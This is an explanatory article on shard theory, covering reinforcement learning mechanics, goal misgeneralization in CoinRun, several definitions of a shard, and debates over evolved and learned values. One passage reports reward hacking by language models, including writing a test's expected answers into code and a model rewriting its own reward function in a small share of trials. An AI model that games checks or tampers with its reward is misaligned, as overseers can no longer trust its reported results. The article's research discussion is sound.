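# What a shard is in shard theory, and attempts to define it precisely

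## Reinforcement learning and the question of what a trained agent wants

Shard theory is a hypothesis about where motivations come from in systems that learn from rewards, including human brains and artificial neural networks. Its central claim is that rewards strengthen many separate pieces of learned computation, called shards, each of which becomes active in certain situations and pushes behavior toward certain outcomes.

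Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed shard theory in 2022. That July, they began a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022), with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) described the aim as explaining how a learner's reinforcement schedule (the rule that determines which states of the world bring reinforcement) relates to the values the learner ends up with. A successful theory would let someone who knew the schedule predict the values in advance. Udell thought the attempt would probably fail, but he saw little support for the competing accounts either. When Pope appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), its host, Daniel Filan, introduced shard theory as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses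 on similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

To see why the question is hard, it helps to know what a reward does to a network.

### From an image to an action

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that a fixed rule computes from what has happened. The agent's policy maps each situation to the probabilities of its possible actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network implements the policy. For a video game, the network takes in the pixels of the screen, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs a score for each available move.

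The network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training has stopped, they stay the same from one screen to the next. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes afresh for every screen. In a network that processes images, a layer typically arranges its activations as a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern across the image. A channel that responds to coins, for example, would hold high numbers where the screen shows something coin-like and low numbers elsewhere.

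The scores at the end are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and z is the logit. Suppose the logits for "left", "right" and "jump" are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies the odds of that action against each of the others by about 2.7.

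### What a reward changes

Policy-gradient methods are a widely used family of training algorithms. The agent plays through an episode, choosing its moves at random according to its current probabilities, and the algorithm adds up the reward. For every move the agent made, the algorithm then works out how each weight would have to shift to make that move more probable in that situation, and it shifts the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. In symbols:

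$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

θ stands for the weights, J for the reward the policy earns on average, τ for an episode and R(τ) for the total reward in it.

Suppose the agent, choosing among the same three moves, happens to go right and receives a reward of 1. If the algorithm could adjust the logits directly, with a step size of 1, it would raise the logit for "right" by 0.76 (one minus its old probability) and lower the logits for "left" and "jump" by their own probabilities, 0.67 and 0.09. The new probabilities would be 0.36 for "left", 0.55 for "right" and 0.09 for "jump". Real updates are far smaller, and they change the weights instead of the logits. The network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update made on one screen also alters the agent's behavior on other screens that produce similar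 activations, which may not be the screens a human designer would consider similar.

Credit assignment is the division of responsibility for a reward among the things that came before it. The formula above is rather crude about time, since it gives every move in a rewarded episode the same push, useful or not. Useful moves are strengthened more overall only because they occur in rewarded episodes more often. Nobody knows in full how the brain assigns credit. Udell suggests an illustrative rule that strengthens whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds, minus those that were running just before. Such a rule would also reinforce many random jitters, and would need many repetitions to separate them from the useful computations.

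This procedure does not specify a goal for the agent. The reward multiplies a change to the network's weights. In the standard set-up, the network does not receive the reward as an input, and after training the policy works without it.

This is one reason to distinguish reward from utility. A utility function assigns a fixed number to each outcome, which ranks the outcomes for an agent. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both attach numbers to events, but a reward changes the agent during training, while a utility function (if the agent has one) describes the agent's current preferences.

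An agent that pursues outcomes also needs to anticipate them. Its world model is its learned representation of its surroundings and of what its actions would cause. A rule such as "if a red disk is in view, reach for it" requires hardly any world model, but walking to a shop because it sells lollipops requires a fairly detailed one.

### An agent with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) has become the standard demonstration that an agent can learn a goal that differs from what it was rewarded for. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.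 When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. The reward itself was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so it gave the updates no basis for favoring one over the other.

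"Go right" is a guess about the agent's goal, since "go to the wall" would explain the same runs. Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by building levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going every time. The training method also used a critic, which estimates future reward to guide updates to the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin in the same training run, so anyone describing the system's goal has to specify which part they mean.

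More varied training makes the failure less common, and randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made it much rarer. Shah and colleagues (2022), who repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can still be close to optimal by the usual measure of average reward if training rarely includes situations where the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behavior. The theorem does not establish which goal an agent will acquire. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still poses the research question of how to predict an agent's behavior in new environments from its training history and its behavior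 in familiar ones.

Another candidate for the goal is the reward signal itself. Turner argued in 2022 that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward for its own sake, and he defended this in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into their code. Turner counts this as exploiting a badly specified task rather than caring about the signal. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward rewriting its own reward function; Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence about tampering, but Turner acknowledges that it does not settle whether a model might choose ordinary actions because they bring reward.

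Turner also withdrew an earlier argument, which assumed that a learner would know nothing about reward early in training and so would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the essay suggested that some recent models do "want" to solve the task in a weak sense, though perhaps only in certain coding contexts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar pattern in its trained model, which had acquired various context-dependent tricks and a slight drive to use them, but no general disposition to misbehave.

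### Looking inside

Different motivations can produce the same behavior, so researchers also intervene on the network's activations. Work on shards often uses two methods, including in the later tests on a network that steers a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese.

Ablation means switching off a component to see what changes. For example, an experimenter can replace a channel's activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If switching off a channel lowered the logit for "left" in the earlier example from 2 to 1, the probability of going left would fall from 0.67 to 0.42. The average is often the safer replacement, because the later layers may never have received a grid full of zeros in training, and the unfamiliar input could itself cause the disruption.

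Activation patching replaces a component's values with other specific values, usually taken from a second run. For example, the experimenter records a channel's activations on a screen where the coin is on the left, writes them into the network while it processes a screen where the coin is on the right, and watches where the agent goes. If the agent now heads left, the channel carries information about the coin's position and the policy uses it. The experimenter can also write in values by hand.

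Both methods give causal evidence, which watching the agent play does not. They are less informative about a component's function. A channel may affect which move the agent chooses on the tested screens but do something else on others. An ablation may also show no effect because another channel carries the same information.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner meant their account to cover people as well as machines, and for people it rests on three assumptions:

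- The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns most of what it comes to do from scratch, starting from circuits that are close to random.
- The brain trains itself by self-supervised prediction, which means that it guesses its own coming inputs, such as what lies at the edge of vision, and corrects itself when the guess is wrong.
- The brain also does reinforcement learning, in which hardwired circuits respond to simple events such as sugar on the tongue and strengthen the computations that led up to them.

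In this picture, the cortex corresponds roughly to the trained network, and the hardwired circuits, which Udell places beneath the cortex, correspond to the rule that assigns reward. The learner builds most of its world model through prediction, because rewards alone are too rare to teach it much about a complicated environment. The hardwired circuits can detect only simple things and have no access to what the cortex has learned about lollipops or other people, so they reinforce its computations more or less blindly.

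Udell himself notes that this arrangement does not easily explain why people seem to get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the fact. It is unclear how learning in the cortex could improve a credit-assignment rule that the genome has fixed. He tentatively suggests that people may learn to choose which thoughts their self-supervised learning trains on, but he does not consider the matter settled.

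CHAI's October 2022 notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* uses a friendship to illustrate how a shard is supposed to form. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. The result is a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is nearby.

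## The 2022 definition of a shard, clause by clause

In the essay that CHAI's notice summarizes, Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". They lead up to this definition with a speculative story about how a simple value might form in a baby who learns to drink juice.

### The baby and the juice

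Suppose the genome builds a reward circuit that takes in the state of the taste buds and the body's need for food, and gives a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. One day the baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The sugar sets off the reward circuit, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After enough repetitions, she has a rule that amounts to "if a juice pouch is in the center of the visual field, move an arm toward it". At this stage, she has only trained reflexes. A pouch behind her doesn't affect what she does, because she has no representation of things she can't see.

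Meanwhile, her brain is learning a world model by prediction, and eventually the model can represent juice that is out of sight. She happens to turn around when juice is behind her. Seeing the pouch triggers the old rule, and she drinks. Credit assignment also strengthens turning around, because it came before the reward. She becomes more likely to turn around whenever her world model places juice behind her. Udell gives a similar example of a baby whose crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger a rule for reaching. The reward then strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

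In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), Leon Lang compares the result of such learning to a tree. The trunk is the action that brings the reward directly, and the branches are actions that lead to situations closer to the trunk. A new action that brings the agent to any existing branch can become another branch.

The last stage of the baby's story is planning. Once she can predict the effects of her movements, she can acquire a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". By now, other rewards have formed other shards, and a friendly adult may be competing with the juice for her attention. If she kept turning from one to the other, she would get neither, so learning tends to eliminate this behavior. Pope and Turner describe the brain's choice of a plan as bidding. Saying that the juice-shard "bids for" juice-drinking plans means only that, when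 active, it acts in ways that made such plans more likely in the past. It may also bid against plans without juice. The bids favor plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, which are not necessarily the plans that bring the most reward. The story does not specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine.

Pope and Turner call each contextually activated component of a shard a subshard. "If a juice pouch is in front of me, grab it" and the tendency to turn around for juice are both subshards of the juice-shard. The subshards of one shard can steer toward different things. In Turner's example, one part of a person's family-shard might steer toward the family being happy, while another steers toward making the person's mother proud. Udell also calls a simple shard a subshard, even when it stands alone.

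### Context, computations and history

A shard's context consists of the inputs that reach it inside the agent. Pope and Turner explain that a circuit in the brain receives signals from certain other parts of the brain, and those signals determine whether it fires. The agent's surroundings matter only through their effect on those signals. If two babies sat in the same room with the same pouch behind them, only the one who remembered the pouch would turn around. Someone alone at home can activate a friendship-shard by thinking of the friend. In a game-playing network, the context of a channel in a late layer is the activations that arrive from earlier layers.

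A shard can therefore become active in situations where it has never led to a reward. Lang notes that neural networks generalize, so a computation that was useful in one situation may also run in similar ones. The definition does not specify how narrow the context has to be. Pope and Turner's examples range from a shard that is active only when a person is hungry and has a lollipop in the middle of their visual field to one that is active whenever a person thinks about someone in particular. If the CoinRun agent heads right on every screen, the computation responsible could count as a shard whose context is the entire game.

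"Computations" refers to what parts of the network do with their inputs, which is slightly different from the parts themselves, though Udell describes shards as subcircuits. On either reading, a shard can respond only to things that the network can detect. For example, a baby who does not yet have a concept of a lollipop can have a shard for bright red disks but not for lollipops.

"Downstream" means that past reinforcement events helped to cause the computations, even if the computations earn no reward now. Lang imagines replacing an agent's reward function with one that never rewards anything. Under some training algorithms, this would freeze the policy, so the agent would carry on as before. A shard's effect can also change as other shards form. In another of Lang's examples, someone develops a desire to see apples, which at first leads to many apples. Later the person comes to value art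 as well, and buys paintings of apples.

Whether two computations belong to the same shard depends on whether the reinforcement events that led to them were "similar", but Pope and Turner do not say how similar the events have to be.

### Donuts and other values

Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions. Their examples include wanting to spend time with a friend, feeling an urge to give money to a homeless person, and being tempted by a nearby donut when hungry. They acknowledge that few people would list donuts among their values, so they prefer to speak of a "donut shard". Aversions also count as values. Someone who once tested positive for COVID and had to isolate alone may be reluctant to take another test, and this reluctance would be a very narrow value.

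Thomas Kwa avoids this broad usage in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022). He calls the directions in which shards steer "behavioral tendencies" and reserves "values" for patterns of behavior that are stable when the agent reflects on them. If a dieter is drawn to donuts and wishes he were not, Pope and Turner would call the pull one of his values and attribute his wish to be rid of it to other shards. Kwa would call the pull a tendency that may never become a value.

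An urge also does not reveal which shard caused it. Pope and Turner describe several ways in which a person might come to want a nearby donut:

- A donut shard is active, because the person can see or smell the donut and the world model contains a short plan for eating it.
- A shard for pleasure is active, and the donut is simply the nearest source of pleasure.
- A social shard is active, because the person's friends are all eating donuts and fitting in has brought rewards before.

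The urge is therefore only modest evidence for a donut shard. Changing the context would help. The social explanation would become more plausible if the urge disappeared when the friends left, and the pleasure explanation would become more plausible if the urge transferred readily to chocolate.

### Three wordings

Other short definitions from 2022 leave out the clause about history. Udell calls shards "contextually activated computations that steer behavior", and Kwa calls a shard "a contextually-activated circuit responsible for some behaviors". Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, condensed the idea to "contextually activated decision influences". The 2026 forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opens with his phrase and is about how the theory has held up now that language models write out their reasoning.

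Pope and Turner's wording is historical, since it identifies a shard by its origin, while Udell's is functional and identifies a shard by what it does. Chan's phrase is also functional, but it requires an influence on decisions, which may be narrower than an influence on behavior. All of these writers believe that reinforcement produces shards, and Chan includes this origin in his longer explanation. The historical wording makes that belief true by definition, whereas the short functional wordings leave it as an empirical claim that could be false.

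The juice-shard satisfies all three wordings. Taken literally, they give different answers in other cases:

| Case | Historical wording (Pope and Turner) | Behavior-steering computation (Udell) | Decision influence (Chan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless action that a reward strengthened by accident | Yes | Yes, if producing a movement counts as steering | Yes |
| Innate reflex | No | Yes | Only if the reflex affects a decision |
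| Computation learned by prediction and never rewarded | No, unless prediction counts as reinforcement | Yes, if it steers behavior | Yes, if it influences decisions |
| Same weights, but no training history | No | Yes | Yes |

#### A useless action

Simple policy-gradient methods strengthen useless moves along with useful ones. Suppose the agent with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for "left", "right" and "jump" jumps needlessly on one screen and receives a reward of 1 on the next. An update applied directly to the logits, with a step size of 1, would raise the probability of jumping on the first screen from 0.09 to 0.30.

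Lang raises this as a problem for the concept. In his paraphrase, a shard contains only computations that were once "useful" for getting the agent to a reward. The jump was never useful, so it cannot belong to a shard, even though training has built it into the agent, at least for a while. The agent would then contain two kinds of reinforced computation, and the theory would describe only one of them.

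The difficulty comes from the word "useful". Pope and Turner's definition does not contain it and requires only that reinforcement produced the computation, a condition the jump meets. Lang himself mentions another problem with requiring usefulness, which arises when a critic guides the updates. The algorithm then strengthens actions that lead to situations the critic rates more highly, even if the critic is wrong. An action may therefore gain strength without ever having helped the agent toward a reward, for example if the critic overrates the wall in CoinRun.

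The drawback of dropping the requirement is that any accident of credit assignment can then count as a shard or part of one. Udell expects such accidents to stay small, because random jitters do not lead to reward reliably enough to build up surrounding subshards. He predicts that they will persist, if at all, as rote tics in particular conditions. This prediction is reasonable, but it does not settle whether a tic is a very small shard or something else. Under Udell's wording, the answer depends on what "steer" means, since a tic produces behavior but does not direct it toward any outcome.

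#### An innate reflex

A newborn closes her fingers around anything that touches her palm. The touch is a context and the grip is behavior, so the reflex is a shard on a literal reading of Udell's wording. Pope and Turner's wording excludes the reflex because no reward in the baby's life produced it. Udell surely does not mean to include it either, but his short definition relies on background to exclude it. He attributes babies' innate behavior to reflexes that the genome builds into the brainstem, and discusses shards as things that reinforcement strengthens in the cortex.

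Whether the reflex fits Chan's phrase depends on what counts as a decision. A grip that happens before the baby has chosen anything hardly seems to influence a decision, but the reflex qualifies if "decision" covers every selection of a movement.

#### A computation learned by prediction

The baby's brain may learn by prediction alone that juice pouches feel cold. This piece of the world model does not steer her by itself, though the juice-shard might use it when she feels around for a pouch in the dark. A functional definition must therefore distinguish steering from supplying information, and none of the short wordings does so.

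A language model trained only to predict text is a harder case. Its learned computations determine every word it produces, so they fit a functional definition fairly well. Whether they fit the historical one depends on how broadly "reinforcement" applies. Kwa defines reward as "something that applies selection to a model", which could include prediction error. Udell treats supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, as the special case of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs do not affect what it observes next. He therefore thinks the theory may extend to such models, though he is less confident about its predictions for them.

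If prediction counts as reinforcement, however, every computation a network has learned meets the historical condition. The condition would then exclude only what was present before training, and another part of the definition would have to distinguish a shard from a piece of the world model.

#### The same weights without the history

In the last case, which is purely hypothetical, a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained CoinRun network. The second network matches the trained one in the probability it gives each action on every screen, and in how it responds to ablation and activation patching. Under either functional wording, if the trained network contains shards, so does the second. Under the historical wording, the second contains none, because no reinforcement event helped produce its weights. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file could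 still contain shards under that wording, because training caused the copied weights.

With a functional definition, a researcher could in principle find shards by examining only the finished network, whereas the historical definition also requires knowing something about how the network was trained. This makes the historical definition harder to apply to a network of unknown origin, but it suits a theory meant to predict an agent's values from its reinforcement schedule.

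### Timidity among sunflowers

To show that their account does not explain just any behavior, Pope and Turner made up a false claim: people reliably become more timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, which makes it easier to sell them things or ask them for favors. The theory could explain this only if past reinforcement had strengthened timidity around sunflowers. A person among sunflowers is aware of the flowers, and past rewards in that context have probably strengthened thoughts such as going to the field or looking at them, but nothing in this history would have strengthened timidity. Pope and Turner conclude that people have no shard that makes them timid around sunflowers.

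A commenter on Udell's overview gives the parallel case of obedience experiments, in which an authoritative man in a lab coat can get people to follow cruel orders. The commenter attributes this to shards for deference that were strengthened by earlier rewards in the presence of similar figures. This explanation gives no reason to expect people to be unusually obedient around chihuahuas.

Lang's complaint that "definitions do not constitute theorems" bears on this argument. He argues that calling certain computations shards does not predict which computations an agent will have. He considers the reply that the definition implies that actions preceding a reinforcement event become more likely after the next update. He agrees that they do, but finds the point somewhat tautological, since policy-gradient algorithms work by making such actions more likely.

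Lang is right about the definition. If people became timid among sunflowers without any relevant history of reward, the historical wording would only mean that their timidity didn't count as a "shard". The sunflower effect is ruled out by the further claims that influences of this kind come from reinforcement and that they are most active in contexts like those in which rewards strengthened them. Even then, the prediction is only that people in general won't be timid among sunflowers, since someone who had a bad fright in a sunflower field might well be.

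For a network that learns entirely by policy gradients, the claim about reinforcement is close to a description of the algorithm. Lang finds it hard to draw predictions from it that are falsifiable but not obvious. He thinks the claim is more informative when applied to people, because nobody knows for certain that human brains learn in roughly this way.

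## Evolved desires and learned desires

Some human desires seem to come as much from evolution as from anything that happens in a person's life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called such desires shards in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), fifteen years before Pope and Turner wrote about shards. He describes human motivation as "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

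The "utility function" is inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Natural selection favors nothing else, so Yudkowsky asks why people want so many other things. An agent that cared only about fitness could work out that it needed food to reproduce, so it would eat without any separate desire to eat. It would give up sweets once they became harmful and would never have sex with birth control.

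He answers that human ancestors had to behave adaptively long before any of them could reason in this way. An animal cannot work out that eating sugary food in the fall will help it survive the winter and mate in the spring. Selection instead produced brains that give an immediate reward for eating such food, because over many generations this reward was correlated with reproduction. When human brains became capable of elaborate planning, people made plans to get what they already found rewarding. Redesigning the system around a single goal would have required far more extensive changes, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. People therefore still want chocolate, and they still want sex when they are using birth control.

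Yudkowsky calls these scattered motives "godshatter". The essay doesn't give evidence for each step of its explanation, but the mismatch it explains is easy to observe.

Yudkowsky uses "shard" somewhat more broadly than Pope and Turner do. In his example, genes build a brain that rewards eating fat, and the animal then learns which prey tastes best. His "thousand shards" include both the reward and the learned pursuit of that prey. Shard theory would assign the reward to hardwired circuitry and treat only the learned pursuit as a shard.

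### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) draw a related distinction in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, arguing that organisms are better thought of as "adaptation-executers" than as "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer does the kinds of things that helped its ancestors reproduce in their environment, whereas a fitness-maximizer would do whatever most helped it reproduce now.

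The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* uses taste as an example. If taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Tastes don't change this way because natural selection acts through differences in reproduction over generations and cannot adjust one person's tastes to their diet.

One critic compares the distinction to saying that the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions rather than seeking good positions. Executing instructions is how it finds good positions, so one description covers how the computer works and the other what it works toward. This is a fair point, and in the environment where an adaptation evolved, "executes adaptations" and "seeks fitness" predict much the same behavior. They predict different behavior when the environment changes, just as "go right"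 and "get the coin" did when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

Calling a trait an adaptation is also a claim about its past. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that a trait is an adaptation only if its advantage over the alternatives helped produce it, regardless of how many children its bearer has. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard depends on the past too, but is less strict, because a shard can include a useless jump that a reward happened to strengthen, whereas a trait that spread by luck is not an adaptation.

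In both the godshatter account and shard theory, a fairly simple signal repeatedly favors some variants over others, producing a creature with many motives, which need not include a desire for whatever the signal measures. In evolution, differences in reproduction change which genes are common in a population over many generations, and children inherit the results, whereas in shard theory, rewards change the connections in a single brain within a lifetime. A baby may inherit a reward circuit for sugar, but she has to learn about juice pouches from experience.

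Fear of death and concern for one's family are harder to classify. Both would have helped human ancestors reproduce, so genes might specify them directly. They would then be desires about things in a person's world model, but reward would not have produced them, so the historical definition would not count them as shards.

### Can genes attach a desire to a concept?

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that genes almost certainly do not specify such desires directly. Applied to fear of death, his argument runs as follows:

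1. People learn the concept of death. The cortex starts out close to random, so a newborn has no neurons that represent it.
2. The neurons that will come to represent the concept are not predictable in advance. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. To make someone afraid whenever she thinks about death, a hardwired circuit would need a connection to those neurons.
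4. Genes would have to specify this connection without any information about where the concept will end up, which they cannot do.

Turner compares this to the problem facing a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, she cannot write code that will read how many trees the AI believes there are, because she does not know where or how the network will represent trees. He concludes that circuits for detecting thoughts of family, of cheating on a partner, or of another person's higher status could not be hardwired for the same reason.

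The argument applies only to direct connections. Genes influence every concept in the brain indirectly, much as a programmer influences a trained network by choosing its training algorithm. Genes can also specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Turner does not object to the idea of a hardwired detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

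The second premise could be wrong, because brains might learn edges, then shapes, then people, and store each in a predictable position relative to the last. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in their brains. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in its usual position would therefore fail in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. This is good evidence that caring does not require such a circuit, but the circuit could still contribute to caring in sighted people.

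Turner also accepts that evolution might have found some other kind of detector. He put the probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8%, then later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz attributed the pecking to innate forces, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements made inside the egg. This shows that calling a behavior innate can keep people from investigating how it develops. The case has little bearing on fear of death, since a chick can peck without any abstract concepts.

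A later commenter described an indirect way for genes to produce fears, which Turner had not discussed. The circuits for bodily fear evolved before the cortex and send it signals about the state of the body. As the cortex learns to predict these signals, its concepts become tied to them. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can then set off the old circuits, even though no gene specified where in the brain that thought would be. Turner granted that genes may have more access to concepts than he had supposed, but he wanted evidence that this access extends to abstract ones. The objection is consistent with his four premises, because the connection is learned. But the premises matter less if genes can reliably produce particular fears this way.

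### The heritability of values

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects Turner's argument in *The heritability of human values* (2022). He points out that genes never need to "scan" a finished organ. Genetic variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. Miller argues that if Turner's reasoning were sound, it would also show that genes could not build a spine or a retina.

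The comparison leaves out the difficult step, since a retina doesn't have to be connected to an idea that its owner will learn years later. Turner agrees that natural selection can favor people who avoid death; he and Miller disagree about how a brain develops that tendency. Miller also cites jumping spiders, which have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, as a case in which the body itself encodes a fear of death. But eyes supply sensory signals, which Turner thinks hardwired circuits can use.

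Miller's main evidence comes from behavior genetics. Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins, who share fewer genetic variants. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and reports that food preferences, moral attitudes and religiosity are heritable too. Heritability can also rise with age, whereas Miller thinks shard theory implies that it should fall as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

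Turner had already answered a similar objection from a commenter. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, but he doubts that genes hardwire it, partly because human ancestors faced little selection for it. Genes might instead adjust the settings of the learning process in the brain areas that usually come to handle mathematics, or affect how neurons there are wired before learning begins. He expects similar explanations for heritable biases.

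Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose account of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, adds that people may also inherit different reward circuitry. He imagines a girl called Alice whose circuitry would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears them during her sheltered childhood. She comes across the arguments as an adult and is drawn to them, so her genes affect her politics more at forty than at ten. Byrnes says he does not know what kind of reward circuit would do this, so the example shows only that learned values could become more heritable with age.

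Miller also cites brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences throughout the cortex, and he takes these to contradict the assumption that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes replies that the assumption is about local connections, and that the large-scale wiring may well be innate. Similarly, an untrained image-processing network already has much of its structure, because each layer feeds into the next and the network processes neighboring pixels together, but it still has to learn every pattern it will recognize.

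Miller's figures are strong evidence against the view that upbringing alone determines values, but Pope and Turner do not hold that view. Pope's rough guess is that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait. He thinks shard theory rules out extreme genetic determinism but does not predict a specific level of heritability.

The heritability figures are much less informative about mechanisms. A heritability of 40% for political values could result from differences in reward circuitry, in learning or in hardwired desires. If everyone had exactly the same hardwired fear of death, its heritability would be zero, because genetic differences would account for none of the variation in it.

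The heritability estimates are disputed. In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, argues that these studies count interactions between genes and shared upbringing as heritability. If a gene made children devout only in devout homes, identical twins would resemble each other partly because of their home, but the standard calculation would attribute the whole effect to their genes.

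The weakness in Turner's argument is that it relies on the difficulty of seeing how genes could locate a learned concept. Miller calls this an argument from failure of imagination. He notes that animals reliably evolve suitable responses to predators, mates and kin, which suggests to him that details of brain development do not constrain evolution much. Turner answers with a hypothetical frog species. Adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, but it has no distinctive look or feel, so evolution cannot give them an inborn aversion to it. A biologist who saw all the frogs' well-adapted fears would probably never notice that this inborn fear was missing. The example shows why observers should be careful about what they infer from successful adaptations, but it provides no evidence that such gaps exist.

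Miller also objects to calling a trait learned just because it needs the right environment to develop. Lungs grow properly only in air with suitable gases, but it would be odd to say they learn their structure from the air. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard avoids this problem because it requires reinforcement events, not just any outside influence. If Alice's genes give her reward circuitry that leads her to authoritarian politics, her attachment to those politics can still be a shard, because rewards within her lifetime produced it.

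### The parts of disgust

A single preference can have both innate and learned causes. Byrnes imagines someone who likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbor called Dani and 5,000 other things. Nobody has a separate gene for each of these. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to liking the chocolate, and genes that affect the sense of beauty probably contribute to liking the river, but a first kiss on the riverbank would also make the person like the river more.

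Byrnes analyzes disgust in more detail, and divides it into three parts:

- **The reaction** is a set of partly involuntary muscle movements, such as a facial expression, together with the feelings that accompany them. Byrnes considers it innate.
- **The concept** is a person's idea of disgust, which belongs to the learned world model and differs between cultures. Byrnes recalls that there may be two distinct disgust reactions, which English speakers group under one word.
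- **The triggers** are the situations, beliefs and expectations that set off the reaction. People acquire them during their lives. For example, hearing someone announce that he is about to lick his armpit may be enough.

Byrnes describes the triggers as a trained output attached to the world model, rather than strictly inside it. This output uses the person's current beliefs or expectations to help determine whether the reaction occurs. It interacts with a hardwired system in the brainstem that receives tastes and smells directly, so a foul taste can cause disgust without any learning.

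The question of whether disgust is innate therefore has no single answer. The innate reaction is not a shard under Pope and Turner's definition, and the concept does not steer behavior by itself. The learned response to a trigger is a better candidate for a shard, because it depends on context and can make someone leave the room. It clearly meets the historical condition if rewards trained it, but less clearly if the brain only learned to predict when the reaction would occur.

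## Reflexes, habits, values and subagents

Learned disgust might make someone leave the room automatically, or because she predicts that leaving will spare her an unpleasant sight. The 2022 definition of a shard does not distinguish between the two. Pope and Turner say that shards range in sophistication from simple if-then rules to ones that consult the world model and plan. Psychologists have long had a test for telling automatic from goal-directed actions in animals, and it applies to shards too, with some complications.

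### From a fixed response to a subagent

The table lists the candidates in order of sophistication, using the child who learns to drink juice.

| Computation | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | A pouch in the center of her visual field triggers an arm movement | A link from one stimulus to one movement |
| Habit | Every afternoon she goes to the kitchen, opens the fridge and takes a pouch | A learned routine, which a whole situation can trigger |
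| Heuristic that consults the world model | She turns around when she remembers juice behind her | Beliefs about things out of sight can trigger it |
| Shard that plans | She pushes a chair to the counter because she predicts that she could then reach the juice | Predictions of what each action would bring |
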